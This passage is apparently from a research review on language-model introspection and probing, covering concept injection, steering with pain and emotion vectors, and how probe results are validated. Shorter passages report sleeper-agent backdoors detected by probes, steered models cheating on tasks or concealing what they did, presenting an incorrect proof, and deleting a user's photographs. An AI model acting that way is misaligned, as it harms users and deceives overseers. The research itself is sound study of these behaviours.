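This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who had a preference but made up the reason for it. Lederman and Mahowald draw this comparison to Nisbett and Wilson's work, but they still regard the detection itself as genuine introspection.

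Their control questions show that the detection is fragile. At many layers, steered Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it reported injections in itself more often, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of cases and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of coherent replies. It reported its own injection more often than it gave either of these answers, so there is some effect beyond a readiness to agree, but the raw detection rate overstates that effect.

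### Could the model be doing something simpler?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means the report has to depend on internal states beyond what the input reveals. The second is second-order computation, which means the network represents something about its own representations. Merely using activations isn't enough, because every layer of a transformer takes them as input. The paper's example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. This rule would detect many injections and have privileged access, but it would not represent the activations as activations.

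Some earlier evidence fails the first condition. In a test by Li Ji-An and colleagues, researchers divided sentences into two groups according to the model's own activations, gave the model labelled examples, and asked it to classify new sentences. Success seemed to show that the model had access to those activations. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the vectors that enter the first layer, before any attention between words, and the classifiers did at least as well as the model. The groups followed properties of the text, such as whether a sentence described an ethical violation. When the researchers built the groups from a direction with no such meaning, the model was barely more accurate than if it had always chosen the larger group.

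Concept injection meets the first condition because the text does not change. But if all trials are either normal or injected, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added "gaslight" trials, in which a passage in the prompt states emphatically that the model is obsessed with a concept, but nobody alters the activations. When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", it reported an injection on 10.9% of real injection trials and 48.5% of gaslight trials.

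That may be partly because the question offers no way to report a manipulated prompt. The models still failed a fairer version that added this as a third answer. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B called real injections "injection" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6% of the time. These results make it hard to argue that the models' reports track interventions on activations in particular.

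Still, the best setting for Llama was an injection at layer 2, where an added vector is probably much like a changed input word. Confusing the injection with a manipulated prompt is therefore less surprising there than it would be two thirds of the way through the model. Llama also answered that nothing had happened on 55.0% of gaslight trials, although the manipulation was visible in its prompt, so some of its failure may come from difficulty with the task in general.

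Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internally caused anomaly already counts as introspection, provided the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state into words. Much of this disagreement is about how strictly to define introspection. A threshold rule would be enough for finding out whether a model can tell that someone is steering it, but one would want the stronger ability before trusting a model's account of why it gave an answer. Singh and colleagues point out that even success on their three-way test would not establish that ability. They would look for an internal feature that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the network also uses for something else, such as hedging its answers.

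### Information that never reaches the report

Models have so far had some success at reporting states known to be there, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found none in the yes-or-no reports of eight open-weight models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the models' computation during ordinary benchmark questions and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUC of about 0.5007, almost exactly chance. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the intervention, probes on the same activations detected it with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One model, Qwen2.5 7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after an intervention and separated the two kinds of run with an AUC of 0.647.

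A second study, Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), used a state that matters more for welfare. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction to Llama 3.1 8B and to the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 while they read neutral tasks and wrote their answers. In a new turn, Ferrara then asked the models what had changed and gave them five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

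Three controls rule out different ways of getting the right answer by accident:

- In a sham run, the model gets the same task and question with no vector, which exposes a model that reports pain whatever happens.
- In an impact-matched random run, the vector points in a random direction, and Ferrara scales it to disturb the model's next-token probabilities as much as the pain vector does. A random vector of equal length might disturb them less, and a model that registered only disruption could then appear to recognise pain.
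- In the text-only condition, the model reads the same transcript, including the answer that the pain vector altered, but with no vector anywhere. If the altered answer is full of self-reproach, any reader could guess that something was wrong. Only reports beyond this level count as evidence of access.

The 32-billion-parameter model never named the injected pain in 2,880 steered trials. Half of these trials used an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights, that Tagliabue and colleagues had made to stop the model from denying feelings. In all 17,640 reports it gave without the adapter, including those from sham runs, the model answered that nothing had changed. The only exception among the smaller models was Llama, which named pain in 4 of 120 trials with one wording at the highest dose, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone.

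The information was still present at the last token before the report, where a probe separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class), compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text was available.

The injected state also affected choices. In a separate task, the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. It never deleted the photographs in sham trials, but did so in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain vector and 16% to 29% under a sadness vector. The difference between the two vectors depended on the alternative. When the other option was a switch connected to nothing, the model without the adapter deleted the photographs in about 56% of trials under either vector.

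### Did the timing or the label cause the silence?

In the main runs, the question came after the steering had stopped, although the model could still attend to the steered tokens. A model might answer differently while the steering is still on, so Ferrara also kept the vector on throughout the question and the report. At about the dose that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher dose, Llama named it in 37.8%. But under the same steering, Llama also named pain in 38.3% of cases when it judged the mood of a neutral passage that it was told someone else had written. The vector was affecting its emotional judgements in general. Any experiment that keeps steering on during the answer needs this comparison, because a changed self-rating may reflect such a general effect rather than a report of the model's own state.

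Models did better at reporting sadness and fear. In 6 of 20 combinations of model, emotion and dose, the steered model named the injected emotion more often when describing itself than when describing the neutral passage.

The label "pain" is also questionable. When Ferrara steered Llama and had it complete sentences ending in "I feel:", 9 of 10 completions at the usual dose contained words such as "guilty", "ashamed" or "worthless". None of the 160 completions, across all directions and doses, contained a word for physical pain. The five options in the main test included nothing like shame, so a model that recognised its state might have had no suitable option to choose. The lack of a suitable option explains a failure to choose "pain" better than it explains a report that nothing changed, which was a separate answer.

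The 32-billion-parameter result also does not rule out a hidden signal like the one Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in a closely related model. Ferrara examined the probabilities of the possible answers only in the two smaller models. In Llama, the pain injection changed the log-probability of the pain option at the last layer by only −0.01, while an ocean injection raised that of the ocean option by 2.22. Those figures include the effect of any clues in the altered text. They make it unlikely that Llama had a strong tendency to answer "pain" that its output did not reveal, but they do not rule this out for the larger Qwen model.

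### When does the answer catch up with the probe?

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tracked how the gap between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own reports changed during training. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the tokens of one of them, and asked which sentence someone had altered. The model chose a number from 1 to 9, so chance accuracy was 11.1%. A probe predicted the number from the activation at the position just before the model's answer.

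| Stage and injection layer | Probe accuracy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens, layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, layer 6 | not compared here | 37.7% |

Early in training, a simple classifier could locate the change almost perfectly while the model was only guessing. By the end, the model's answers were nearly as accurate as the classifier, without any assistant training. This is consistent with the finding that yes-or-no detection appears only with preference training, because a model that must pick one of nine sentences can't fail by answering "no" and doesn't need to know how an unaltered run would differ.

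The last row of the table is a reason to be cautious about negative results. Moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 reduced the model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%, so a researcher who had tried only layer 6 would have badly underestimated the model's ability. The high figure also needs caution. The added vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and at layer 0 it must have obscured much of the information about the words themselves, so finding the altered sentence may have been similar to finding one that no longer made sense.

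An injection leaves a detectable trace even in a network with random, untrained weights. A probe on such a network located the altered sentence with 37.2% accuracy, compared with 11.3% when trained on shuffled labels. In another experiment, with no question in the prompt and a stronger injection, accuracy in random networks was 31.5% immediately after the list and still 21.5% after 256 more tokens. Attention spreads a large disturbance to later positions whether or not the network has learned anything. A decodable trace at the readout position is therefore very weak evidence that the model can use it, and locating the altered sentence need not involve broad access to the model's own computation.

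### Training a model to report

Training might teach a model to report information that is present but that it doesn't otherwise report. Ferrara trained adapters on transcripts whose text was identical in every condition, so the answer could be found only in the activations. On held-out tasks, the adapted 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reported the right condition every time. The 32-billion-parameter model did the same with the wording it had trained on. The test was therefore sensitive enough to register a correct report.

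The skill hardly extended to new states. Ferrara trained a Qwen adapter on six directions and tested it on five others. With the wording used in training, it named the new directions correctly in 0% to 6% of cases. It always reported sadness as pain, the closest direction it had learned. An adapter for Llama named none of the new directions. A model trained this way works much like a probe that outputs words, and it also needs labelled examples of each state. Its reports are poor evidence about the original model, since the training may have created the ability.

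Macar and colleagues got better generalization from a smaller change. They trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activations, and detection of concepts outside the training set rose by 75 percentage points with no increase in false positives. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it contains no information about which concept is present, so it must have helped the model use information already in the network. Gemma also improved at naming the concepts, though by less, and the injected concept may have contributed to this because it was still steering the reply.

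Training can also produce accurate reports that nobody has trained for. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters with randomly generated preferences. One character might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. The training data contained only choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how much weight each attribute had. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

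The components that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting in models built on the later checkpoint (similarity 0.34) than in models built on the earlier one (0.08). This is some evidence that the later models' reports came from the same source as their choices. But the preferences are lasting dispositions, so a model could report them from stored knowledge about a character without detecting anything about its current state.

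### Injected states and ordinary ones

An ordinary state develops over many layers and usually fits the text. If something like gloom builds up while a model writes about tomatoes killed by frost, it comes from the events described, the question and the words already in the reply. An injected concept, such as "ocean", is added at one layer, often as the same vector at every token, and is unrelated to the conversation. The mechanisms that Macar and colleagues found seem suited to detecting this kind of injection. They might not respond to gloom in a reply about gloomy events, so a model that reports 20% of injected concepts won't necessarily report 20% of its ordinary states, or any of them.

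Failing to report an injected state also doesn't mean a model would fail to report a natural one. Gemma's stated confidence draws on a state from before the request, and an artificial vector may miss the route that carries such information. Lindsey's "bread" experiment is closer to ordinary use because the model has to judge whether a word was its own, but he still created the earlier intention by injection. None of these studies shows that a model can report a naturally occurring mood.

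Under some prompts, some models' reports can depend on their activations in ways that the visible text does not explain. These models are better at detecting that something is unusual than at identifying what it is. The evidence does not show that models can generally inspect their internal states, or that these reports involve second-order computation. Most of the models tested are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026, which could do better.

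Qwen's sampled answers showed no trace of a signal that was strong a few layers earlier, and in the pain study the model reported no change even though a vector was altering its choices. So if a model says in a welfare interview that it feels nothing, that answer alone should barely lower the estimated probability that it has a consequential internal state.

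## How does a probing classifier read a state?

When the models in the pain study reported that nothing had changed, Ferrara could still detect the injected state with a probe. A probe avoids the risk that asking a question will change the state being measured, but researchers have to train it on examples whose labels they already know, and those labels may correlate with other properties of the examples. If the sad examples are also shorter than the happy ones, a probe for sadness may detect length instead.

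### Building a probe

Computer code is a good first example because tests can label it as working or not, without human judgment. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tests whether a model's activations indicate that its code will work before it has written any. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 programming problems, and automatic tests sorted its first attempts into passes (about 40%) and failures.

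Di Cicco froze the model's weights and trained only the probe. For each problem, the probe received one activation, a list of 2,560 numbers from the last token of the prompt. No code existed at that point, so the activation could not contain any. Di Cicco fitted the probe on 80% of the problems, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The average AUC was 0.881.

The classifier must be tested on unseen problems because a linear classifier with 2,560 weights can fit almost any labelling of 355 examples, even labels assigned by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that it detects the state.

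The choice of layer can inflate a result too. If a researcher tries eight layers and reports the best, that layer's score may be partly luck. Di Cicco therefore chose the layer within each training set, by splitting that set again, and used the test set only once. The choice of layer hardly mattered in this case, because the eight candidates had cross-validated AUCs between 0.873 and 0.878. The readout position can matter more. Gemma's confidence, for example, had a causal effect at one newline but not at the next token.

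The number of training examples a probe needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule for comparing two probes. A small pilot study estimates the difference between their accuracies, and a formula then gives the number of training examples that should keep chance from shifting either accuracy by more than half that difference. For a difference of ten percentage points and activations of 4,096 numbers, the formula gives about 40,000 examples. It doesn't guarantee that limit, however, because it seriously undercounts the possible probes. It multiplies the number of weights by the number of values each can take, when it should raise the number of values to the power of the number of weights. Still, in the paper's experiments, datasets of the recommended size had at least an 80% chance of revealing the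 difference.

Studies of internal states often use far less data. Martorell and Bianchi built their affective probes from replies to 20 to 24 questions under each of two opposite instructions. That may be enough to detect a contrast as large as happy versus sad, but far too little to rank two probes whose scores differ by a few points.

### From an activation to a score

Di Cicco's probe is a logistic regression. For a probe that separates happy from sad, the formula is

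P(happy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation, w contains one weight for each of its entries, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the formula gives high probabilities to the correct labels. It usually also penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the sample.

A simpler method uses only the average activation of each group, μ. The probe's direction v is the difference between the averages, scaled to length one:

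v = (μ_happy − μ_sad) / |μ_happy − μ_sad|

score = v·h

Suppose activations had only two entries, and the average was (1, 4) for the sad examples and (4, 0) for the happy ones. Subtracting the sad average from the happy one gives (3, −4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, −0.8). A new activation of (3, 1) scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0. The point halfway between the averages, (2.5, 2), scores −0.1. Since 1.0 is higher, the new state falls on the happy side. The score has no natural unit, so 1.0 isn't an amount of happiness and can only be compared with other scores from the same probe.

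This method ignores how much the examples vary within each group. Suppose the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 16. Martorell and Bianchi divide each entry of the difference by its variance, which here gives (3, −0.25) and makes the second entry almost irrelevant. An activation of (2, 1) then scores 5.75, below the midpoint's 7.0, which puts it on the sad side. With the unadjusted direction, it scores 0.4, above the midpoint's −0.1, which puts it on the happy side. Logistic regression also responds to this variation, because it fits the individual examples rather than their averages. Two reasonable probes trained on the same data can therefore disagree about the same state.

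When a study covers many emotions, researchers can compare each one with the average of them all. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure with Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 12 stories for each of 171 emotions on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200. Every emotion appears with every topic, so differences between topics should largely cancel out. Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be clear by then. He then averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average over all 171.

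The last step removes variation unrelated to emotion. Hollowell found the directions along which activations vary most in neutral dialogues, took enough of them to account for half of that variance, and removed them from every emotion vector.

### Where the labels come from

Facts about the world give the most reliable labels, but a probe can predict them from something other than what it is meant to measure. In the coding study, the length of the prompt alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco fitted a regression that predicted each of the state's 2,560 numbers from the prompt's length, subtracted the predictions and trained the probe on what was left. The AUC fell only to 0.842, so length explains little of the result. But the problems also varied in difficulty, and Di Cicco did not control for this, so the probe may just detect hard problems. The study also doesn't show that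 the probe adds any information to the probabilities the model gives to its own tokens.

A probe's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes on Llama-2 could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. *World Properties without World Models* reproduces this with the 7-billion-parameter version, where the probe explained about 88% of the variance in the coordinates of unseen places. Predicting the average location for each place's country explained 96% to 97%. Within countries, the probe's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35. When the researcher held out a whole continent at a time, the probe's predictions were worse than giving every held-out place the average coordinates of that group. The probe had mostly learned which country a name belonged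 to, and a random split hid this because the training set included other places from the same countries. For an emotion probe, the equivalent test would hold out whole topics, writers or kinds of situation.

Researchers can't look up whether a model is sad, so to study moods they usually tell the model which emotion to express. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* uses input texts without emotion words and argues that any difference in activations must therefore come from the emotion mechanism rather than the input. But the cue that tells the model which emotion to express also differs between the conditions, and the wording of the replies may too. A probe trained on acted moods may therefore detect the mood that a text expresses.

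Stories raise a further problem because their labels describe a fictional character's emotion. The labels do seem accurate, since Hollowell read 300 of Claude's stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. But Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that the same representation in Sofroniew and colleagues' work responds to the situation of a character, the user or the model itself. It also tracks whichever emotion matters in the current passage rather than a lasting mood. Hollowell found similar vectors in a base model, so their presence alone isn't evidence about an assistant's own state.

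Researchers can avoid the question of whose state it is by basing the labels on a known intervention. If they add one vector in half of the runs and another in the rest, the labels are correct by construction. But the probe may then detect the trace that an added vector leaves even in an untrained network. A probe that recognises an injected pain vector may not recognise anything that arises in an ordinary conversation. Testing a probe on labels from a different source than its training labels gives some protection, because the same flaw is less likely to affect both.

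### When the probe learns the task itself

Activations may encode some properties along a curve rather than a single direction, and a linear probe can miss these. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, might detect them. But it may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, in which case its success is little evidence about the model.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. The probes read activations from ELMo, an older language model, and predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "frost" might have tag 12 in every sentence. No rule of grammar connects words to these tags, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag.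 They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one at the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising random tags. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real labels (92.3%). Reducing the number of hidden units helped, but dropout, a popular technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

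Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which a probe can use to look up that word's usual tag.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the dispute that followed. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers who want to estimate how much information the activations contain should use the most powerful probe available, since a weak one will underestimate the amount. They proposed a different control, which compares the information in the activations before and after applying a function to them. Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz then showed that the two criteria are almost equivalent in theory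 and practice.

The amount of information in the activations is an odd thing to measure, though, because a network computes them from the text, so they can't contain more information about a property of the text than the text itself does. Injected states are an exception, because those activations also depend on something outside the text. A powerful enough probe could also redo the network's analysis itself, so it is more useful to measure how easy the information is to extract. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed estimating how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which counts both the probe's errors and its complexity.

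A probe's accuracy on the control task depends partly on which activations it receives, although the task assumes that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared the trained GPT-2 with a copy with randomly reset weights. On the control task, a linear probe scored 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the reset copy, while a nonlinear probe scored 69.6% and 45.7%. A likely reason is that the probe must recognise a word before it can recall the word's tag, and the trained network makes words easier to recognise.

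Another method uses no separate probe. It learns a series of vectors that are placed before the text and make GPT-2 itself output the tag. Its selectivity was the worst of the three methods tested, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But it looked best on the untrained network, where lower accuracy is better. It reached 13.1% there, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.8%. The best method therefore depended on which of these two standard controls was used. Selectivity seems most trustworthy for comparing similar probes on the same activations, and less so for comparing layers or models.

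### Baselines for moods and other states of a whole text

Control tasks work because words recur, so a random tag learned for a word in one sentence applies to the same word in another. Mood and the correctness of a solution are properties of a whole text, which usually appears only once, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to such properties.

Researchers can shuffle the labels among the examples and train the probe again. Nothing it memorises will then help with new examples, so its accuracy on them should be at chance. If accuracy is higher, the training and test sets may contain near-copies of the same text, or the researcher may have picked the best of many attempts. Shuffling can reveal such faults in the procedure, but it can't show that a probe meant to detect sadness is detecting text length, because it also breaks the link between the labels and length.

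An untrained network gives a different baseline. It has the same architecture as the trained network but has learned nothing, so whatever a probe can decode from it comes from the input, the architecture and the probe. In the study by Li and colleagues, the linear probe identified 38.8% of parts of speech from the untrained GPT-2 and 89.6% from the trained one. Training accounts for most of the probe's accuracy above chance, but reporting only the 89.6% would overstate how much the network had learned.

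For emotion and pain, a more informative test is how well a probe can do from the words alone. The probe can read the input embeddings, the table entries that enter the first layer. Hollowell found that the main pleasant-to-unpleasant axis of the emotion vectors was already present in the embeddings. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.48 there and 0.72 at layer 31 of 46. The correlation for the calm-to-excited axis depended much more on the layers, rising from 0.18 to 0.67, but this result held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions.

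A related baseline averages static word vectors, which we saw can distinguish stories about different emotions. *World Properties without World Models* applies this baseline to the sentences that Tagliabue and colleagues used to find their pain direction. Counting keywords separated pain sentences from matched controls with an AUC of 0.73, static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, and 25 language models reached 0.91 to 1.00. The language models' figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of many layers.

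The gap was clearer when the controls described intense positive experiences. Static vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71, while every language model separated the two sets. A classifier can distinguish neutral controls from the target mostly by vocabulary, so a good test needs controls that resemble the target in everything except the state. Sofroniew and colleagues used even closer controls, with scenarios in which one quantity changes and the wording stays almost the same. Averaged word vectors can't do well on such a test, so success on it is better evidence about the model.

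### Removing what a probe found

None of these baselines shows that the model uses what the probe decodes. A network may compute something for an early step and leave the result in the residual stream, where a probe can find it long after it was last used. Researchers have to intervene on the model's activations to test whether it uses the decoded information.

One test deletes the property and measures what the model can no longer do. For a direction v of length one, the deletion is

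h̃ = h − (v·h)v

In the two-dimensional example, the activation (3, 1) scored 1.0, so it becomes (3, 1) − (0.6, −0.8) = (2.4, 1.8), which scores zero. The sad average (1, 4) and the happy average (4, 0) both move to (2.56, 1.92), so this probe can no longer separate them.

In a real model, another probe might find the same property along a different direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a probe, removed what it had found, and trained a new one on the remainder, repeating this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They did this to the final activations of BERT, an older model that predicts words in a sentence, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

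| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing either kind of part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions, so BERT appears to use it. Probes also detected the starts of phrases with accuracy well above the 59.3% achieved by always giving the most common answer, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase result alone shows that a property can be easy to decode without being important to the output.

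Removal can exaggerate a property's importance. To erase grammatical dependencies, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Removing that many would destroy almost any information, which is why the random control did nearly as badly. When they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered to 92.7% after the removal of detailed parts of speech but only 73.8% after the removal of dependencies, so removing dependencies had destroyed other information too.

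The removal test can also miss a property that matters. The model may have a second copy of the information that the linear probes did not find, or it may have used the property in an earlier layer. In the results above, BERT's input also included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but a property that seems useless in one task may have some use in another.

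Researchers can also replace information instead of deleting it, using activation patching. They run the model on a happy text and save the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction. Then they run the model on a sad text and replace the corresponding part with the saved one. If the output becomes happier, the model can use what lies along that direction. Kumaran and colleagues similarly swapped whole activations at the newline, and the stated confidence changed. Patching depends on choosing the right layer and position, so if the output doesn't change, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

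### Steering as a test of a probe

Steering pushes the activation along the probe's direction. Adding three times v to the sad average (1, 4) gives (2.8, 1.6) and raises its score from −2.6 to 0.4, which is on the happy side. Adding any multiple of v always changes the score by exactly that multiple, so evidence that steering works has to come from what the model does next, not from the score.

Martorell and Bianchi gave a second model pairs of replies steered in opposite directions and asked which one better expressed, for example, happiness. For every combination of steered model and state, the second model chose the intended reply more often than chance, with accuracies from 63% to 97% and a median of 82%. The directions therefore influence how the replies sound. But a direction for expressed mood would pass this test as easily as one for a mood the model itself was in, so steering, like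 the labels, can't distinguish between the two.

Steering can also work through something that only accompanies the labelled state. Peiris reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it more likely to cheat on tasks, though its output showed no visible desperation. Steering it away from calm also increased cheating, but the text then contained capitalised outbursts and interrupted sentences. Peiris suggests that the steering vectors may represent situations, such as having few options left, which people often describe in emotional language.

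In one episode in the Mythos Preview system card, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The desperation score rose during its attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and the scores for hope and satisfaction rose while it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that these changes fit a change of situation, from being stuck to presenting finished work, better than they fit an emotion. I don't find this a strong reason to give up the emotional reading, since people are often satisfied with wrong proofs.

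The stronger part of the objection is that a training story about desperation nearly always describes someone with few options left, so the difference of averages contains both the emotion and the predicament, and steering changes both. Stories that keep the predicament and vary the emotion would help separate them. As another test, Peiris proposes applying the emotion probes to episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had reported that other tools found features for concealment and avoiding suspicion in these episodes. If the emotion scores stayed flat, the probes would be missing something that matters for safety.

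A failed steering test is hard to interpret too. The vector may be too weak or applied at the wrong layer, and a much stronger one can garble the text regardless of what it represents. The vector's effect also needs to be compared with those of random vectors of the same length, because in the two smallest LLaMA models, only half of the probes moved the self-ratings more than every random direction did.

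### When detection is enough

Some uses of a probe don't require a causal claim. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from pairs of short exchanges in which the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous and the answer was either yes or no. These examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the probe identified triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99.

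A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can do so whether or not the model uses that direction, but it might not work in other settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the triggered activations were so far from the normal ones that many directions would have separated them, and harmful intentions that nobody deliberately trained into a model might not stand out as clearly. If developers use a probe as a training target, it may also stop measuring the same thing, because training can change the activations it reads without changing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

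## Do activations hold more than the output shows?

A probe sometimes gets the right answer where the model gets it wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained a linear classifier on activations at the tokens that state an answer. The classifier was better than other methods at choosing among several answers the model had generated. Many later papers make similar claims about hidden knowledge, meaning information in a model's activations that is missing from its output.

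But the model also outputs the logits from which software picks the word on the screen, and these may already contain what the probe found. Whether the knowledge counts as hidden therefore depends on whether "output" means only the word or includes the logits.

### From the last activation to the answer

Suppose a prompt gives a statement and asks whether it is true, with YES and NO as the only possible answers. The network computes each token's logit as the dot product of the last layer's activation, h_L, with a learned vector for that token. Let u be the vector for YES minus the vector for NO. The difference between the two logits, called the logit margin, is then

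m = u·h_L

If software picks the token with the higher score, the answer is YES when m is above zero and NO when it is below. The margin depends only on the activation, and the answer depends only on the margin. Each step can lose information about whether the statement is true, but it can't add any. With V for the true label and I(V; x) for the number of bits that x provides about V,

I(V; answer) ≤ I(V; m) ≤ I(V; h_L)

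A model might have margins of 6 and 7 on two true statements and 3 and 4 on two false ones. All four margins are above zero, so the model answers YES every time. It is right half the time, but its answers don't show which statements are true. Both true statements still have higher margins than both false ones, so the margin's AUC is 1, and raising the threshold from 0 to 5 removes every error.

The inequality applies to the best possible use of each quantity. A probe trained on limited data can do worse than the margin. The inequality also covers only the last layer at the position where the answer starts. Many probes read an earlier layer, and information can drop out after that layer or arrive later from other positions.

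Most of the loss comes from keeping only two logits. Qwen3-1.7B's final activation has 2,048 entries, and the model computes about 152,000 logits from it, one for each token in the vocabulary. All the logits together are normally enough to solve for the activation, so information missing from the margin may still be elsewhere in the logits.

### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a pattern much like the one in the toy example when they studied Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They used 600 logical arguments, made by writing each of 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas. The model read the premises and a candidate conclusion, and had to answer YES or NO when asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 trials used the true conclusion, and the rest used a false one that differed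 by a single change of meaning, such as an added negation.

The model answered YES on all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was 50%. Villuri and colleagues then trained a linear probe on 29 of the proof structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every structure. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the logit margin, which needs no training, reached 0.887. The margin was positive on every trial, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold.

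To correct the answers, the researchers fitted only a new threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. The fitted threshold was about 2.93 instead of 0, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without labels, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as the new threshold. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero. The ranking of the trials changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the margins before and after. The examples seem mainly to have removed a bias towards YES. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, probably because the extra tokens allow more computation.

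The results for larger Qwen3 models show what changes with size:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice limited to YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
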